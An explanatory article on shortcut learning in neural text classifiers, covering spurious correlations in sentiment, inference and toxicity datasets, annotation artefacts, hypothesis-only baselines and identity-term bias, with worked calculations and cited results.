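# Shortcut learning in neural text classifiers: how neutral words come to drive predictions

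## Text classifiers and what a shortcut is

Critics liked many of Steven Spielberg's films, so a program trained on past reviews to tell positive ones from negative ones can learn to treat the name "Spielberg" as a sign of praise. Wang and Culotta (2020) pointed out in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* that if Spielberg makes a bad film, the program may label its negative reviews as positive.

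A text classifier is a model that takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list, with a probability for each label. A neutral word is one whose meaning gives no reason to choose one label over another, such as a director's name in a film review. If that name appears mostly in positive reviews, its link to the label "positive" is a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds in the data but is not part of the task, though researchers dispute exactly where to draw that line. A classifier that relies on the link has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on ordinary test data but fails when the correlation is gone. A model trained on data that contains a spurious correlation does not always learn the shortcut.

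Research on shortcuts often uses three tasks. One is sentiment analysis, which means classifying whether a writer's view of something is positive or negative. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the snippet "awful pizza and ridiculously overpriced" as a negative example.

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In a later draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) take an example from MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset. The premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful", the hypothesis is "Tourist Information offices are never of any help", and the label is contradiction. The labels follow what a typical reader would conclude, which is a looser standard than formal logic.

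The label is "neutral" when the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. In one MultiNLI example, the premise is that Jon walked back to the town to the smithy, and the hypothesis is that Jon travelled back to his hometown. The pair is labelled "neutral" because the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The label describes how two sentences relate and is unrelated to the term "neutral word". A neutral word in a hypothesis can push a classifier towards any of the three labels, including "neutral".

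Toxicity detection sorts online comments by whether they are rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to drive someone out of a discussion. One of the datasets that Wang and Culotta used consists of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where a toxic comment might call another editor an idiot. Up to ten people rated each comment, and its score is the fraction who found it toxic. Wang and Culotta counted scores of 0.7 or more as toxic and 0.5 or less as non-toxic, so the labels treated as correct reflect the judgments of a few raters.

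### From a text to a label

The simplest classifier worth studying is a bag-of-words logistic model. It counts how often each word in its vocabulary occurs in the text and ignores the order. Each word has a weight, positive if the word counts towards the label and negative if it counts against. The model multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias:

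z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The total z is the logit, the raw score for the label. It can be any number, so the model uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. If the probability is above 0.5, the model predicts "positive".

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a short film review, using six features instead of a whole vocabulary. The reviewer calls the film hokey and its writing second-rate, but enjoyed it anyway.

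| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words ("great", "nice", "enjoyable") | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the review's length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |
| Bias | | | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The prediction is correct, but it depends on the review's length, which contributes 2.93 even though it expresses no opinion about the film. The positive and negative words alone add up to −2.5. Without the length term, the logit drops to −2.10 and the probability to about 0.11. The weights are invented for teaching, but a real logistic classifier computes the same sum, which does not distinguish terms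 that express an opinion from terms that don't.

With more than two labels, each label gets its own weights and its own logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. An NLI classifier produces three logits.

Much of the research on shortcuts concerns a more elaborate kind of model, the transformer, and in particular BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues developed at Google (*BERT*, 2018). BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It puts a special classification token at the front and, for a task like NLI, a separator token between the two sentences. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token, its position and which sentence it belongs to. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector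 has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from all the other tokens, to the left and to the right, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about a river than in one about an investment account. The last layer's vector for the classification token represents the whole text. As in the logistic model, BERT multiplies this vector by a set of weights to get one logit per label, then applies softmax.

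BERT learns in two stages. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in a corpus of books and Wikipedia articles, about 3.3 billion words, and trained the model to guess them from their surroundings. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Neither task needs labels. In fine-tuning, they added the final set of weights and adjusted the whole model on labelled examples of one task. For a two-label sentiment task, this adds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to the 110 million already set in pre-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes this design in its account of fast alternatives to large language models.

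In a bag-of-words model, "spielberg" has one weight that you can look up. Wang and Culotta did this for a model fitted to film reviews and found the weight strongly positive. BERT has no single weight for the name's effect, which depends on every other token in the review, so testing whether the name is a shortcut requires an experiment.

### Training, and why the ordinary test misses shortcuts

Training requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is, usually cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. For the review in the table, the loss is −log 0.70, about 0.36, if the correct label is positive, and −log 0.30, about 1.2, if it is negative. Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation, means finding the weights that minimise the average loss over the pooled training data.

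The search goes in small steps, and in the logistic model each step changes a word's weight in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by the word's count in the text. Suppose all weights start at zero, so that the model gives every review a 0.5 probability of being positive, and the first training example is a positive review in which "wonderful" and "Spielberg" each occur once. With a step size of 0.1, the value Jurafsky and Martin use in their example, both weights go up by 0.05. They go up equally because the update depends on the error and the word's count, not on the word's meaning.

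Developers then test the model on texts it did not see in training. Normally they shuffle their labelled collection and set part of it aside. This is an in-distribution test, since the test and training data come from the same source and were collected in the same way; papers often write "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. It catches a model that has merely memorised its training texts, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the spurious correlation is present in both parts of the shuffled collection. Suppose 90 of the 100 reviews that mention Spielberg are positive. A random fifth of them will contain roughly 18 positive reviews and 2 negative ones, so a model that uses only the name will get about 18 of the 20 right. Exposing the shortcut requires an out-of-distribution test, on data drawn differently, such as reviews from another source or period, or reviews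 that someone has selected or edited so that the correlation disappears or reverses.

An experiment by Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, shows how much the ordinary test can miss. They removed the word "honestly" from a set of Yelp reviews and then put it back in a pattern: in none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, half of the three-star reviews, three quarters of the four-star reviews and all of the five-star reviews. After fine-tuning on these reviews, BERT predicted the rating correctly for 63.4% of test reviews that followed the same pattern. When they reversed the pattern, so that all the one-star reviews and none of the five-star reviews had "honestly", accuracy fell to 36.4%. They also planted a similar pattern in four emotion categories from Go Emotions, a dataset of texts labelled by emotion. Reversing that pattern cut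 accuracy from 91.4% to 20.3%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

These conditions are extreme, because few neutral words in real reviews can be so closely tied to a rating, and reversing a correlation is a harsher test than removing it. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to how classifiers perform in everyday use. But a developer would have seen the 91.4% figure and could not have predicted the drop to 20.3% from it.

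*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that passes in-distribution tests but fails out-of-distribution tests. The paper distinguishes shortcuts from three other kinds of rule. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new data from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. The intended solution passes both kinds of test.

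Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but dropped to chance when the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned position. Shape would also have separated the training images, as would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the images marks shape as the right rule, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution depends on who is judging. A rule can therefore be called a shortcut only once someone has decided what the task is. That decision is easy enough for a director's name but difficult for many other words.

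### Clever Hans

Geirhos and colleagues list the Clever Hans effect among the earlier names for shortcut learning. The name comes from a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran tests, described in *Clever Hans*, that varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which the public demonstrations had not done. When Hans had to read numbers off cards, he got 98% right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did.

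Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he certainly could not. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without meaning to when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw it. His public performances were in-distribution tests, because the questioner always knew the answer and stood in view. His answers there were correct, but even a hundred more of them would not have shown the audience that he relied on the cue.

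A test for shortcuts that only partly removes a cue can miss a subject's complete dependence on it. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had managed to see around them. He got 72% of those doubtful trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, so Hans was right in about half of his "unseeing" trials and would have seemed not to need a visual signal at all.

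In 2019, a year before Geirhos and colleagues wrote, Benjamin Heinzerling had already made the comparison with language models in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*. He described Niven and Kao's work on a test of argument comprehension. Given a claim and a reason for it, the model had to choose which of two further statements made the argument valid. Guessing would score 50%, the best earlier system scored 71%, and BERT scored 77%. Niven and Kao were suspicious of this result, so they counted words and found that the presence of "not", "is" or "do" in a statement predicted the right choice better than chance. They then gave BERT the two statements without the claim or the reason, which left no argument to assess, and it still scored 71%. When they built a version of the dataset in which the cue words no longer favoured either answer, BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

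## How the wording of inference datasets gives the label away

Words like "not" also predict the label in SNLI and MultiNLI, the two large datasets behind much of the research on NLI. The link comes from how the datasets' makers asked people to write sentences.

### Writing a sentence to fit a label

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. To make it, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the caption of a photo without the photo. This caption served as the premise. The worker then wrote three new captions as hypotheses: one that was definitely true of the photo (labeled entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). In the example from the instructions,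 the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", and a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

Film reviews are written before anyone uses them as labelled examples, but for SNLI about 2,500 workers repeatedly had to write sentences to fit a given label. Any habit that made this quicker, such as using "not" to make a caption false, created a correlation between a word and a label.

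Bowman and colleagues checked the labels by having four more workers label about 57,000 of the pairs, and for 98% of these at least three of the five labels agreed. So the labels are mostly right for someone who reads both sentences. The check did not expose the problem because the wording of a hypothesis can give away its label even when the label is right.

MultiNLI followed nearly the same procedure. For *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) wanted more varied language than photo captions, so they took premises from ten genres of English, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government reports. For each premise, workers wrote a sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The 387 workers produced 433,000 pairs. The training data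 and the "matched" test set use five of the genres, and the "mismatched" test set uses the other five.

### The words each label attracts

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, went looking for traces of the workers' habits. They called these traces annotation artefacts, meaning clues to the label that come from how people wrote or labelled the data. For every word and label they computed the pointwise mutual information:

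PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

This score is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they do so more often. The researchers also added 100 to every count, which keeps very rare words off the top of the list.

Negative words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are especially common in contradictions, because the easiest way for a worker to write one is to deny the caption. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI's training hypotheses, all of them in contradictions. Other words common in contradictions have no negative meaning. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and 86% of the uses of "is sleeping" are in contradictions. The figure for "a cat"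 is 85%, probably because so many of the original photos show dogs.

To write something certainly true, workers made the caption vaguer. They replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", "beach" with "outdoors", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For the neutral label, they added a detail that the caption left open, which explains why "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because" are associated with that label. Román Jaimes gives the example of a man doing tricks on a dirt bike. The neutral hypothesis is that he is practising for BMX, which may be true, but he could also be doing it for fun.

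The example in the instructions probably primed workers to write some of this, as Gururangan and colleagues suspect. Its true caption contains "animals" and "outdoors", its possible caption gives a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and all three features are common in what the workers wrote.

The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven tokens or fewer, while the median neutral one has nine, and about half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses just by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

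None of these words determines the label by its meaning. "Nobody is in the street" contradicts a premise about a parade but follows from one about a deserted street. So even "nobody" is a neutral word in this task, and its link to contradiction comes from how people wrote the data.

### Classifying without the premise

If the wording of a hypothesis gives away the label, a classifier should be able to predict the label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained such a hypothesis-only model with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and adjacent word pairs. It classified 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

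The two MultiNLI scores are close even though the mismatched genres were absent from training. This suggests that most of the clues come from the writing task rather than the subject matter. The wording in MultiNLI still reveals less about the label than the wording in SNLI, perhaps because MultiNLI's premises are more varied.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, using a neural network that reads the hypothesis word by word in both directions. For two of these, SNLI and MultiNLI, workers wrote the hypotheses. For five others, workers only labelled pairs that researchers had assembled, mostly automatically. The remaining three are conversions of datasets built for other language tasks.

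| Origin of the pairs | Dataset | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers wrote hypotheses | SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| | MultiNLI (matched development set) | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| Workers labelled pairs | SciTail | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| | JOCI | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| | Add-one RTE | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| | SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| | Multiple Premise Entailment | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Converted from other tasks | Semantic Proto-Roles | 86.6 | 65.4 |
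| | FrameNet Plus | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| | Definite Pronoun Resolution | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The gain was by far the largest on SNLI, which fits the account of workers' habits. Those habits can't explain every gain, though, because the model also gained 21 points on Semantic Proto-Roles, whose hypotheses no worker wrote. Anyone who knows what the words mean can judge many of these hypotheses without a premise, such as the claim that some experts were sentient or that a campaign was. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, since the model is using a regularity of the real world.

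In FrameNet Plus, bad grammar can give the label away. Its makers produced some of the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in a word that did not fit, which led to sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the dataset's hypotheses. Of those that the model correctly marked as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly marked as not entailed. The model had apparently learned to treat bad grammar as a sign of non-entailment.

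Román Jaimes repeated the SNLI test with ELECTRA-Small, a compact transformer, which scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. Román Jaimes concludes that 61.6% should replace 33.3% as the baseline, and that anything a model scores between the two probably comes from spurious correlations. A newer model can clearly still find the clues, but a hypothesis-only score depends on the model and how it was trained, so 61.6% is best read as a minimum for how much the hypotheses give away. FastText scored higher in 2018, and in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), BERT reached 72% using only part of SNLI's training data.

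A low score without the premise is harder to interpret than a high one. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, tested two models with 27 billion parameters. Given both the premise and the hypothesis, the models had F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 77% to 88%. Without the premise, they scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. The paper presents this as evidence that the dataset has no simple annotation artefacts.

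A hypothesis-only model's failure is evidence against single words giving away the label. But Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) that this test can miss a trivial clue. They planted code words so that A in the premise with B in the hypothesis always meant entailment, C with B meant contradiction, and E with B meant neutral. B alone doesn't predict the label, so a hypothesis-only model fails, but a model that sees both sentences can memorise the combinations without understanding the text. SICK may be a naturally occurring example. Poliak and colleagues' model could not use SICK's hypotheses alone to predict the labels, yet Gururangan and colleagues cite work from 2014 in which negation and shared words were highly predictive of them.

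The 67% shows that a model can score that high on the hypothesis's wording alone. It doesn't show how much an ordinary NLI classifier relies on that wording, because the model that was tested had no premise to use. Srikanth and Rudinger, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), took examples that a hypothesis-only model got right and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. Models trained on both sentences could still follow the premise, even though the hypothesis strongly suggested the original label.

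### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which their fastText model had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" examples, which it had not. They then trained three of the best NLI models of the time in the normal way, on both sentences, and scored them on each part of the SNLI test set.

| Model | Full test set (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
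|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |

All three models lose more than 20 points on the hard examples. The losses are larger on MultiNLI, where the best model's accuracy drops from 87.6% to 64.1% on the matched set. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts" and that the field had overestimated its progress.

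I would put it less strongly, though the direction is right.

The hard examples are those the fastText model got wrong, so a classifier that used only the same clues would score 0% on them. These models got around 70%, so they must have used the premise. The hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artefacts.

*Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, November 2025) supports that caution. The study used 276 easy and 285 hard hypotheses from SNLI. RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, was fine-tuned on NLI data. Its score fell from 98.9% on the easy sample to 83.1% on the hard one. The researchers also built a system that turned the premise into a picture and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the hypothesis from it. This system was not fine-tuned on SNLI, but its score fell by about the same amount, from 90.6% to 74.7%. A gap between easy and hard hypotheses is therefore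 weak evidence that a model learned its habits from SNLI's training data.

Their next test isolates the hypothesis better. They replaced every premise with "Something is happening" and counted how often each system still gave the original label. "Neutral" is then a reasonable answer to nearly every hypothesis, and a system that always gave it would match about a third of the original labels in both samples. RoBERTa matched 51.4% on the easy sample and 28.1% on the hard one. The hard figure is below chance because the clues in hard hypotheses tend to point to the wrong label. The 23.3-point gap shows that the hypothesis's wording affects RoBERTa's answers. The gap for the picture-based system was 8.5 points.

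Still, RoBERTa's accuracy on the easy sample fell by almost half without the real premises. If the model had relied on the hypothesis alone, its accuracy would not have changed.

### How a writer's habit becomes a statistical link

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple mathematical model of how such clues arise. The model assumes that if writers had no bias, a word would appear equally often with each of two labels, A and B, though not everyone accepts this assumption. A writer draws an example at random from this unbiased supply. If the example combines the word with label B, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again. Otherwise, the writer keeps it.

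Let f be the share of examples in the unbiased supply that contain the word. A draw has the word and label A with probability f/2, and the word and label B also with probability f/2. The chance that the writer rejects a draw and starts over is therefore fr/2. The example that the writer finally keeps can have the word and label A either because it came up straight away or because it came up after a rejection:

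P(A, word) = f/2 + (fr/2) · P(A, word)

Solving for P(A, word) gives f/(2 − fr).

The probability that the kept example contains the word at all, with either label, follows in the same way. The writer accepts the word with label B only a fraction 1 − r of the time, so:

P(word) = f/2 + (f/2)(1 − r) + (fr/2) · P(word)

This gives P(word) = (2f − fr)/(2 − fr). Dividing P(A, word) by P(word) gives label A's share among the texts with the word:

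P(A | word) = f/(2f − fr) = 1/(2 − r)

The f cancels, so the share is the same for rare and common words. For example, suppose 200 drafts contain the word, 100 for each label. With r = 0.5, the writer keeps all 100 drafts with label A and about 50 with label B, so about two thirds of the remaining drafts have label A.

SNLI has three labels. If the writer rejects the word with probability r under both of the other labels, the same reasoning gives 1/(3 − 2r).

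| Rejection probability r | Share with two labels | Share with three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.833 |

By this calculation, the 86% for "is sleeping" corresponds to a rejection probability of slightly over 0.9, and "nobody is" corresponds to a probability of almost 1.

A real dataset is a sample, so the observed share will differ somewhat from p = 1/(2 − r). If n texts contain the word, the variance of the observed share is p(1 − p)/n, or (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n). The paper squares the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² in this formula, which seems to be a mistake. At r = 0 the printed formula gives 1/(16n), but the significance test later in the paper uses the standard 1/(4n).

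The formula shows why collecting more data of the same kind does not help. With r = 0.5, the observed share will typically be within about 0.047 of 0.667 for 100 texts and within about 0.005 for 10,000 texts. The larger sample makes the estimate ten times more precise but does not move it towards 0.5.

With more data, even weaker habits become detectable. A writer with r = 0.1 produces a share of 0.526. In 100 texts, this differs from an even split by about half a standard error, which is too little to detect. In 10,000 texts, the difference is more than five standard errors, and a classifier trained on them has a small but reliable clue.

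Gardner and colleagues' model describes the result of a bias, and they don't claim that it describes how workers write. An SNLI worker starts from a label and thinks up a sentence, rather than sorting through finished examples.

Hiring more writers would help only if their habits differ. If one writer overuses "cat" in contradictions and another overuses it in entailments, the two habits cancel out. Shared habits don't cancel, and SNLI's writers may have had some in common because they all read the same instructions, with the same example about two dogs.

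Changing the task given to workers is more promising. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, collected five sets of 8,500 examples, one with the MultiNLI procedure and four with variations on it. In one variation, the three text boxes already contained a copy of the premise, and the worker edited it to fit each label. This largely removed the link between negation and contradiction without creating a strong new one. However, the cleaner data did not produce better models, at least on the researchers' main measure. They gave a model extra training on each set before training it on eight other language tasks, and the set from the MultiNLI procedure gave the best results.

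### When language models write the hypotheses

Researchers now often have language models write training data, which is cheaper than hiring people. Proebsting and Poliak tested whether this removes the artefacts. They gave SNLI's original instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises. Then they trained BERT on the hypotheses alone.

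The clues came back stronger. An earlier version of the work, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, prints the accuracy for every combination of training and test data:

| BERT trained on hypotheses from | Tested on SNLI (%) | Tested on Llama-2 (%) | Tested on Mistral (%) | Tested on GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
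| SNLI (human writers) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

BERT hardly needed the premise to classify pairs with GPT-4's hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of these pairs by hand and agreed with 94.3% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI itself, so bad labels don't explain the result. Surprisingly, the top right figure shows that a model trained on human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on those of other humans. GPT-4 therefore seems to use the same wording patterns as human writers, but more consistently.

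GPT-4's entailed hypotheses often contain "person" and "outdoors", and its neutral ones add friends, teams and enjoyment. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of them. Mistral similarly repeated "sitting on a bench". A simple word-counting classifier using only ten well-chosen words passed 60% accuracy on each of the three model-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat guessing the most common label.

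Some of the clues come from the prompt. The word "there" opens the true caption in the prompt's dog example. It occurs 16,707 times in Mistral's hypotheses, and the label is entailment in 99% of those cases.

The comparison with human writers is not entirely fair. SNLI's workers were given a page of advice that warned against reusing a sentence, while the language models saw one premise at a time and had no access to their earlier hypotheses, thousands of which involved people swimming. Proebsting and Poliak also used a single prompt and did not filter the output, though many makers of such datasets do. All three models date from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

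Changing the writing task can avoid the problem. Román Jaimes had a newer model, GPT-5 mini, rewrite each premise so that the label changed but keep the hypothesis the same. Each hypothesis then appeared once with its old label and once with a new one. In the resulting test set, the phrases that had been the strongest clues appeared with their usual label exactly half the time.

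## Names, topics and identity words in sentiment and toxicity data

Neutral words in reviews and comments correlate with labels because of what people write about, how others judge it, and which texts end up in a dataset. Instructions like SNLI's can't explain these correlations, because film critics and forum users don't write to fit a label.

### Words that weigh as much as opinions

Wang and Culotta fitted a bag-of-words logistic model to 10,662 sentences from film reviews and examined the words with the largest weights. The positive words included "spielberg" and "animated" alongside "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The negative words included "heavy" and "seagal" (Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films) alongside "boring" and "failure". "Seagal" had a larger negative weight than "failure".

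Topic words and brand names can also become shortcuts. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, found "patio", "burgers" and "donuts" among the shortcuts in restaurant reviews, and "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart" among those in reviews of kitchen goods. In one complaint about a product that let bread go mouldy, replacing a single "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) points out that if a well-known person's name often occurs in negative contexts, a model may treat unrelated sentences containing it as negative too.

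A transformer has no single weight per word, so a correlation in the data is only a reason to suspect that the model relies on a word. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched two sentiment datasets for surface patterns that a trained classifier relied on, and confirmed none. They used a language model to generate candidate patterns from a sample of 5,000 training texts, so the search could easily have missed a name that occurs in a few dozen reviews.

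### Sorting the words

Wang and Culotta wanted to automatically separate spurious words like "spielberg" from genuine ones like "enjoyable". They first had two people sort high-weight words from four datasets. A word counted as genuine if, all else being equal, the annotator would expect it to help determine the label, and as spurious otherwise. The two annotators agreed on 96% of the words and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations.

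That level of agreement applies to words out of context. Wang and Culotta note that "joke" is praise in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes and an insult in "This movie is a joke", so no single judgment of the word fits both sentences.

The automatic method borrows an idea from medical research, where a treatment effect is the difference that a treatment makes to otherwise similar patients. Here the "treatment" is the presence of a word. For each sentence containing the word, the method takes up to five words on either side and uses BERT to find the most similar context in a sentence without it. It then compares the labels of the two sentences, +1 for positive and −1 for negative, and averages the differences over all N sentences that contain the word:

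effect(word) = (1/N) · Σ (label of sentence − label of its match)

For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one, so the pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". The match for "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" is "it works under the direction of kevin". Both sentences are positive, so the pair adds 0 to the sum for "spielberg".

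The average alone did not separate spurious words from genuine ones well. Many sentences have no close match, and comparing two unrelated sentences provides little information about a word's effect. In Wang and Culotta's film example, spurious and genuine words had similar estimated effects, but the genuine words had closer matches. The researchers therefore trained a second logistic model, a word classifier, on the hand-sorted words. Its inputs included the estimated effect, the effect among the five closest matches, several measures of how close the matches were, and the word's weight in the original model.

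The table gives the word classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column is for a classifier trained on the other dataset for the same task.

| Dataset | Spurious / genuine words | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 / 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
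| Kindle book reviews | 119 / 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 40 / 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 72 / 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are clearly better than chance but well below those of the human sorters. On the Kindle reviews, the classifier put about one pair in three in the wrong order. Many of its errors involved words too rare to have good matches. The scores in the last column are more encouraging because they suggest that people could sort words once and reuse the result on a related dataset.

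Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original sentiment and toxicity models, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tested the models on a minority group of sentences, where the spurious word points to the wrong label (as in a negative sentence containing "spielberg"), and a majority group, where it points to the right one.

On the minority group, AUC rose by up to 0.20 for film reviews and 0.30 for Kindle reviews. AUC is undefined for the toxicity data because each test group has only one label, but minority-group accuracy rose by up to 20 points on the Wikipedia comments and 30 on the tweets. On the majority group, AUC fell by about 0.20 in both sentiment datasets. Because the majority group was larger, performance on the two groups combined gradually declined. The test sentences all contained high-weight words, so the gains and losses are larger than they would be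 on ordinary text.

### Why harmless comments get flagged

In toxicity detection, the neutral words that cause most concern are names for groups of people. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of classifiers that label "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. Dixon, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to show that imbalances in the training data can produce such errors.

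The main dataset for studying the problem is CivilComments, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. It contains about 1.8 million comments from online forums. Paid raters judged the toxicity of every comment, and for 450,000 they also marked which identities the comment mentioned. Raters can recognise that "same-sex marriage" concerns sexual orientation, which a search for fixed terms might miss. Overall, 8.0% of the comments were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mentioned women, 15.0% of those that mentioned men and 28.4% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

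A simple calculation shows how this can lead a classifier to flag a harmless comment. A toxic share of 8.0% corresponds to odds of 0.087, and 28.4% to odds of 0.396, about 4.6 times higher. Suppose the rest of a comment gives it a 20% probability of being toxic, or odds of 0.25. A model that treats the mention of gay people as independent evidence would multiply these odds by 4.6, raising the probability to 53%, enough to flag the comment. If the rest of the comment gave a probability of only 5%, the mention would raise it to about 19%, and the comment would pass. A real model need not combine evidence this way, but the example shows why borderline comments are most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

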